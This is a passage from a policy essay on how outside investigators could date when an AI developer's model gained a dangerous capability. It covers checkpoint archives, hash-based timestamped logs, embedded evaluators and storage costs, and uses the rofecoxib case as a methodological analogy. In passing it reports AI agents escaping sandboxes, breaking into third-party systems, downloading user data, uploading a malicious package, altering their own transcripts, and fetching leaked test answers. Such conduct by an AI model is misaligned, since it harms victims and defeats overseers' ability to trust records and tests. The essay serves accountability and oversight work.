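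Joseph Ross and colleagues tested the placebo claim directly in 2009. They had data on individual patients from 30 placebo-controlled trials that Merck had run before the withdrawal, with about 20,000 participants. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that some of the data became available only through lawsuits, and that six unpublished trials accounted for 36% of the patients studied against placebo before APPROVe. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots:

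| Data available by | Risk relative to placebo | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | Below 0.001 |

On this evidence, the risk was detectable in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. A clearer result was not available until April 2002.

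Merck's spokesman, Rogers, replied in a letter to the Irish Times, *Nothing is more important than patient safety*. He pointed out that lawyers suing Merck had paid the researchers as consultants. He objected that the researchers had ignored the formal review of which events involved blood clots, and had counted electrocutions, infections, injuries and events that occurred long after patients stopped taking the drug. By his account, Merck's regular analyses had shown no increased risk compared with placebo until the APPROVe trial, and the company withdrew the drug within a week of those results.

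The objection about payment is a good reason to check the work, but Merck had at least as much at stake. The objection about irrelevant events is weaker than it sounds. Electrocutions should be about equally common in both groups, so counting them would normally make a real difference harder to see. The choice of events still matters when a result is as borderline as the one for June 2001.

When a developer learned of a capability is a separate question from when the model first had it. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Merck didn't give that analysis to the regulator promptly. The figures cover deaths from all causes, so they don't prove that Merck recognised a heart risk, but they gave it a strong reason to look for one.

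Researchers who used patients' health records instead of trials got different dates again. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in European records by the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, which used British records, found a statistically significant association only after the drug had been on the market for three years. The estimated increase in risk hardly changed between the second year (48%) and the third (46%), but by the third year there were enough patients to make it statistically significant.

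An investigator can treat a developer's old test results in the same way, adding them in date order under a fixed definition to find when they would have revealed the capability. The investigator should date each result by the day it reached the developer's files when establishing constructive knowledge, as with Merck's unpublished trials, and by the day of publication when establishing what outsiders could have known.

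Checking after every new result also increases the risk of a false alarm. If an investigator tests accumulating data at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19% even when there is no real effect. An investigator should therefore ask for stronger evidence than a single p-value just below 0.05, or give more weight to a finding that still holds when later data are added, as both rofecoxib findings did.

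### What can go wrong

AI investigators can test old models again if the checkpoints still exist. This is a large advantage over the rofecoxib researchers, who could not repeat a trial from 1999. In the invented example, if the March and April checkpoints were missing, the earliest verified success in the tests would date from May 1. A gap therefore tends to favour the developer, whatever its reason for deleting the files. The investigator should report the gap and never count a missing checkpoint as a failed test. In the Hugging Face case, outside reviewers could not run the main model, so most of the evidence has to come from the transcripts.

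The tools may also have changed. An old checkpoint can fail because a program it needs has disappeared from the internet, or succeed because the rebuilt sandbox has a weakness the original lacked. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a test and 73.4% with a full one. The best check is to rerun a model whose original scores survive. If it scored 40 out of 100 then and scores 12 now, something is wrong with the new setup. A small difference means little, because ten identical reruns on one software test varied by up to 6 points.

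Leaked answers are a further risk. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, two families of models fetched the published solution in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet. Answers can also get into the training data. If someone published a test in March, a model trained on text from April may have memorised the solutions, and its higher score would look like a sudden new ability. Testers can avoid this by writing new tasks, because a checkpoint saved last year can't have trained on a task written this week.

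Someone may also change the definition after the scores are known. There can be a good reason for this, such as discovering that a task was impossible. The investigator should then report the date under both definitions, the reason for the change, and the name of the person who asked for it.

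## What an archive must hold for outsiders to date a capability

An investigator can rerun an old checkpoint or search an old transcript only if somebody kept it in usable form. A developer has to choose what to keep before an incident, without knowing which checkpoints and transcripts will matter. It can base that choice on the dating procedure, because each step needs particular material.

### What to keep

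| Item | What an outsider can establish with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, including those of internal models | Date of presence, to within the gap between two checkpoints | Nobody can test what the old model could do, only read what it happened to do |
| Versions of the harness, sandbox and tests | Whether an old failure came from the model or from the setup | Testers can't repeat the test with the methods of the time |
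| Instructions, token budgets and numbers of attempts | How hard the developer tried to draw the capability out | "It failed our test" means very little |
| Full transcripts, with a time for each action | Date of first record, and how events line up with a victim's logs | The order of events depends on estimates |
| The raw score of every attempt, including failures | Upper limits on success rates, and progress before the first success | Nobody can test a claim that the capability appeared suddenly |
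| Alerts, with who opened them, when, and what they decided | Dates of knowledge and constructive knowledge | Both dates depend on what staff remember |
| A log of deletions | Which quiet months had no incidents and which have no records | A gap looks like good behaviour |

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a capability. Weekly checkpoints let a tester place the onset within seven days at best, while finished models alone may leave a window of several months. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An archive of only finished models would also lack the checkpoints from that earlier stage.

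Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research and the models' possible interests, not legal evidence, but the promise should let a tester run a released Claude model years from now. It doesn't clearly cover intermediate checkpoints, however, and the model in Anthropic's January break-in was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing the released version wouldn't establish what the early version could do.

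Weights alone are also not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To make a test repeatable, the developer has to store the whole sandbox as a disk image, with copies of every program the agent could download.

Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments" covering intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. The reward signals, which are the scores the model's attempts received during training, belong in the archive because they help an investigator judge whether escapes rose because the model became more skilled or because it tried more often.

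METR asked for similar material in July 2026, when it proposed that developers log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Among other things, they would try to determine whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is longer than many companies keep their logs. A developer should therefore switch off automatic deletion within hours of an incident, before anyone starts writing an explanation.

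### Proving that a record is old and unaltered

An outsider who receives a transcript dated March 10 needs to know that it existed on that day and that nobody has edited it since. Decades ago, cryptographers solved most of the problem of proving both.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the most common one, turns "hello" into a string that starts 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts 185f8db3. Changing one character of a long transcript alters the hash just as much, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore give outsiders the hash today and the transcript years later, and the outsiders can check that the two match. The hash alone doesn't reveal the transcript. For short records, such as "escaped: yes", the developer should add some random characters before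 hashing, since an outsider could otherwise hash every likely answer and see which one matches.

A trusted timestamp establishes the date. The developer sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described the idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and their company later printed a hash in the New York Times every week. Anyone backdating a record would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

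With an append-only log, the developer can timestamp a whole day's records at once. Suppose the invented developer finishes a million runs on March 10, including the one in which an agent escapes. Its software works through these steps:

1. It hashes each transcript as soon as the run ends.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single "root" hash remains.
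3. At midnight, it sends the root to two timestamp services and to an outside evaluator.
4. It includes that root in the next day's records, so that each day's root depends on the one before.

In November, a court orders the developer to hand over the transcript of the escape. To check it, an investigator needs only the transcript and about 20 hashes, because a million records take about 20 rounds of pairing. If these produce the root that the evaluator received in March, the transcript existed by midnight on March 10 and has not changed since. If the developer has deleted the transcript, its hash remains in the log, and the developer has to explain what the missing record was. Web browsers already rely on logs built this way to detect fraudulent website certificates.

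A timestamp proves that a record is at least as old as the stamp, which prevents a developer from backdating it. But a developer under suspicion usually wants the capability to be dated late, and it could wait until June to stamp a transcript from March. Stamping must therefore happen automatically on a fixed schedule, and the evaluator should ask about any day without a stamp.

Hashing the weights also prevents the confusion that GM caused by changing a switch without changing its part number. If every transcript includes the hash of the weights that produced it, the records will distinguish two versions of a hosted model even when the developer changes the weights and keeps the name.

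METR found that agents altered parts of some transcripts during OpenAI's July evaluation, so the software that records and hashes agents' actions has to run where no model can access it.

### What hashes and timestamps can't show

Even a perfect log can't show that something was left out. If an engineer runs a test on a machine outside the archive, or two managers talk in a corridor about an escape, there is no record to hash. A hash also doesn't make a record accurate, because the developer can hash a false transcript as easily as a true one.

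An outsider can find some of the gaps by comparing records from different systems. If the billing system charged for a million runs on March 10 and the archive contains 990,000 transcripts, 1% are missing. METR used a similar method in the Hugging Face case. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because many were missing small parts. This was possible only because the message board and the transcripts were separate records. An archive should therefore include different systems' records of the same events, even though this looks wasteful.

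### Who should hold the archive

| Custodian | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It has all the material and can run the models | It may gain from a late date, and it can delete things |
| Escrow agent, a company that stores material for others under contract | It has no interest in the date | It may not notice that a deposit is incomplete, and it can't run the models |
| Government institute | It has expertise, and a law could give it the power to demand records | Ministers may put pressure on it, and foreign developers may refuse to cooperate |
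| Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the developer's offices | They understand the material and can see it before an incident | The developer can end their access and redact what they publish |

Embedded evaluators have received the most attention. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

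Anthropic can still redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. If METR dated a capability on these terms, readers who trust METR could rely on the date but couldn't check it.

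An earlier review had worse terms, because Anthropic could have vetoed all of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the risk report itself, so there was less to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness.

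In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of them has the job of dating a capability, but their access could help with different dates:

| Assessor | What it examines | Date it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Presence and first record, for that run only |
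| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, in training, tests and internal use | First record of such behaviour |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | Constructive knowledge, if the tests could have found a problem |
| Goodfire | What happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Probably none, unless it publishes dated findings |

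METR's access is the closest to what an investigator would need. Apollo Research also has broad access, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts only six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

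One of Apollo's terms is especially important for establishing when OpenAI knew about a problem. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team understood a problem in May, Apollo would need a ticket or message from May to publish that without OpenAI's attestation. It may still report that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an employee can be wrong about what colleagues knew, but it makes the archive's written records more important.

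Critics doubt that embedded evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A commenter on the forum version of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* similarly objects that the reviewers' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it isn't financially dependent on the companies in the usual way. But funding doesn't guarantee access, and evaluators who lose access also lose the evidence unless they have kept copies.

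Evaluators could at least keep the hashes. A root hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of daily root hashes would fill less than 12 kilobytes and reveal nothing about the models. A developer could hardly call this a security risk, and if it later dismissed the evaluators, they could still prove that an old transcript had changed.

### Records that outside testers already have

Companies and institutes that test models before release also hold a scattered archive. Apollo received access to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and to another on January 26, according to a passage from Anthropic's report on the model quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. An early version of the same model broke into third-party systems that month. Apollo wasn't testing for hacking and may have had a different checkpoint, but its transcripts could establish some of what an early Opus 4.6 could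 do by a known day. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment from July 9, two days before the confirmed intrusion at Hugging Face. That assessment compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints.

A tester may know more than the developer. When OpenAI described a test in which a model had attacked a real website by mistake, its statement that the model had found and used credentials for the site relied on an investigation by Irregular, the company that ran the test. An investigator should therefore send preservation letters to testers too. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses the confidentiality and publication terms that testers accept, which may indicate what they can share voluntarily and what will require a subpoena.

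Thieves also target outside custodians. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions are sensible for test results, but storing a frontier model's weights would require much stronger ones.

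It would be reasonable for the developer to keep the working copies of the weights and for an escrow agent to hold an encrypted second copy without the key. A court or government institute could hold the key, and embedded evaluators could hold the hashes and regularly check that the stored checkpoints still run. A dishonest developer would then have to deceive several organisations with different interests. Getting access to a checkpoint would be slow, but this is tolerable because investigators rarely need an old one within a day.

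### What could be public

The best-known public archive of company records is the tobacco collection at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits by US states in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release internal papers, and the 1998 settlement required the companies to put them online. The collection now has more than 14 million documents, and researchers have used them to compare what the companies knew with what they told smokers. The university's library also holds the DuPont papers that Gaber and colleagues used to study PFAS.

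The states now investigating OpenAI could ask for something similar in a settlement. The tickets, drafts and staff messages would go to a public library after a few years, with personal details removed. Dates, authors and recipients should stay visible, because without them outsiders could not use the collection to establish who knew what, and when. Weights and working attack methods could never go into a public archive.

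Some transcripts can be published much sooner. Anthropic released the transcript of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can now dispute Anthropic's reading of what the model recognised, although they can't determine from one transcript when the model first had the ability.

### How much storage it would take, and for how long

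Developers don't publish the figures needed for an exact estimate, so this one uses round assumptions for one large developer in one year.

| Material | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 5 training runs, 50 checkpoints each, a trillion weights at 2 bytes per weight | 500 TB |
| Transcripts | 500 million, averaging 100,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token | 200 TB |
| Sandboxes and harnesses | 2,000 disk images of 10 GB | 20 TB |
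| Server logs and alerts | 50 billion entries of 500 bytes | 25 TB |
| Total | | 745 TB |

Two copies come to 1,490 terabytes. At $23 per terabyte per month, a typical list price for ordinary cloud storage, they would cost about $411,000 a year. That is roughly the value of the computing credit that METR's reviewers used at OpenAI in six days. At $1 per terabyte per month, a typical price for storage where data takes hours to retrieve, they would cost about $18,000 a year.

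The estimate could easily be several times too low. A developer that stores every attempt from training might have ten times as many transcripts, which would more than triple the total. A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger than the weights alone, which are all that testers need. The guards, the staff who keep old software working and the chips for rerunning old models would probably cost more than the disks. Even so, cost is a weak reason for a company that trains frontier models to keep nothing.

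It is a better reason not to keep everything forever. The developer could sort the material into tiers:

| Keep for | Material |
|---|---|
| Permanently | Root hashes, the list of model versions, run counts, raw scores and the deletion log |
| Ten years | Checkpoints that staff tested for dangerous capabilities, released or used for internal work, with the matching harnesses and sandboxes, all alerts, and any transcript that somebody flagged |
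| Three years | Other weekly checkpoints, thinned to one a month after the first year, and all remaining evaluation transcripts |
| One year | All other training transcripts, followed by a random 1% sample |

One year is a sensible minimum for keeping transcripts. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a developer that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have lost the record of it. Keeping only a random sample of the training transcripts after that year does less harm to estimates of how often a behavior occurs than to the date of its first recorded case. If one in 10,000 of 500 million transcripts shows an escape, a 1% sample still contains about 500 escapes, but it has only a 1% chance of containing the earliest.

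### Theft, privacy and trade secrets

The most serious objection to an archive is that someone could steal the weights. A stolen checkpoint can't be recalled, and one from before a model's safety training may be more willing to help a criminal than the public version. The developer already has to protect its newest weights, so storing old ones with them adds less risk than a second site would. Encrypting the copy at the second site and keeping the key at another organisation reduces that risk. If thieves have a 2% chance per year of stealing the copy and a 2% chance of stealing the key, they have a 0.04% chance of getting both, provided the two thefts are independent. The chance would be much higher if someone bribed or threatened people at both places. For the most dangerous models, it may be better to have no second copy and rely on the hashes to reveal a deletion.

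A developer that tests an archived model on its own machines can also read the testers' questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. For example, a secure chip could run the sealed test on the sealed weights and confirm that the weights' hash matches the one in the log. The developer would learn nothing about the test, and the testers would know they had the right checkpoint.

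Most evaluation transcripts contain no personal data, but transcripts of a break-in may contain the victims' data. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company in one incident. The developer should remove such data from the working copy and record in the deletion log what it removed, when and why. Customers' conversations should stay out of the archive unless somebody flags them as part of an incident. The archive could therefore miss a capability that first appears in a customer's session, but that risk doesn't justify storing everyone's conversations for years.

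Trade secrets justify some redactions. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator can usually state when a model first escaped a sandbox without explaining how the developer trained it. If the precise date might reveal the schedule of a secret training run, the developer could publish the week and show the exact day to a court. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. This would suit dating well, because a claim such as "on March 1, no model of ours could escape this sandbox" specifies a capability and a date without revealing training methods.

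### Would an archive discourage testing?

The research on disclosure duties predicts that a developer might run fewer tests if every result could be used in court. The usual remedy, which aviation and medicine have both tried, is to keep some safety findings out of lawsuits.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and American law bars its accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Board's regulations allow the use of its investigators' factual reports, so a claimant can use the facts but not the Board's conclusion about the cause. Airliners must also carry flight recorders, so airlines can't protect themselves by recording less.

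Pilots can send NASA confidential reports of problems that no recorder would catch. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes aren't covered. The system has run since 1976 and receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so the protection probably encourages reporting. But it gives airlines less protection from passengers than it gives pilots from their regulator. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal court refused to treat pilots' reports under a different voluntary programme as privileged in the passengers' lawsuits, yet airlines continued to run such programmes. This suggests that people will report even without complete protection from claimants.

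The evidence from hospitals is weaker. Hospitals work with specialist safety organisations to get the Patient Safety Act's protection for their analyses. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and 80% of those said the feedback had helped prevent harm. The hospitals were describing their own programmes, so the 80% figure may be too high.

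An earlier study by the same office, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that staff had not reported 86% of harmful events to their hospitals' internal systems. Staff didn't think most of the unreported events needed reporting. The data came from 2008, before the Act's system was fully working, but most states already gave some internal reviews legal protection. Such protection can't make people report what they don't recognise as a problem, and a developer similarly can't report what is in a transcript that nobody has read.

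There is also a strong case against protection. An injured person may be unable to understand a million transcripts without the developer's analysis of them. Companies may also move ordinary records into the protected category. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a hospital argued that its incident reports were protected because it had placed them in its patient-safety system. Florida's Supreme Court disagreed because state law required the hospital to keep those reports anyway. Fear of lawsuits can also be exaggerated. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, though claims may have been falling for other reasons.

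The aviation rules are the better model for AI because they combine compulsory recording with limited protection. A law could require developers to keep the archive and protect only the analyses that engineers write after an incident. A developer that did not keep the archive would lose that protection.

Even this narrow protection could hide the date of knowledge. In the invented case, the researcher who read the March transcript on June 15 might have written a memo about it. If the law protected the memo completely, the developer could withhold from the court the best proof that anyone understood the escape before July 1. The archive should therefore include an unprotected entry for the memo, like those in a privilege log, that also identifies the transcript. A court could then see that the researcher analysed the escape 16 days before the damage, without reading the researcher's opinion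 of the colleague who closed the alert.
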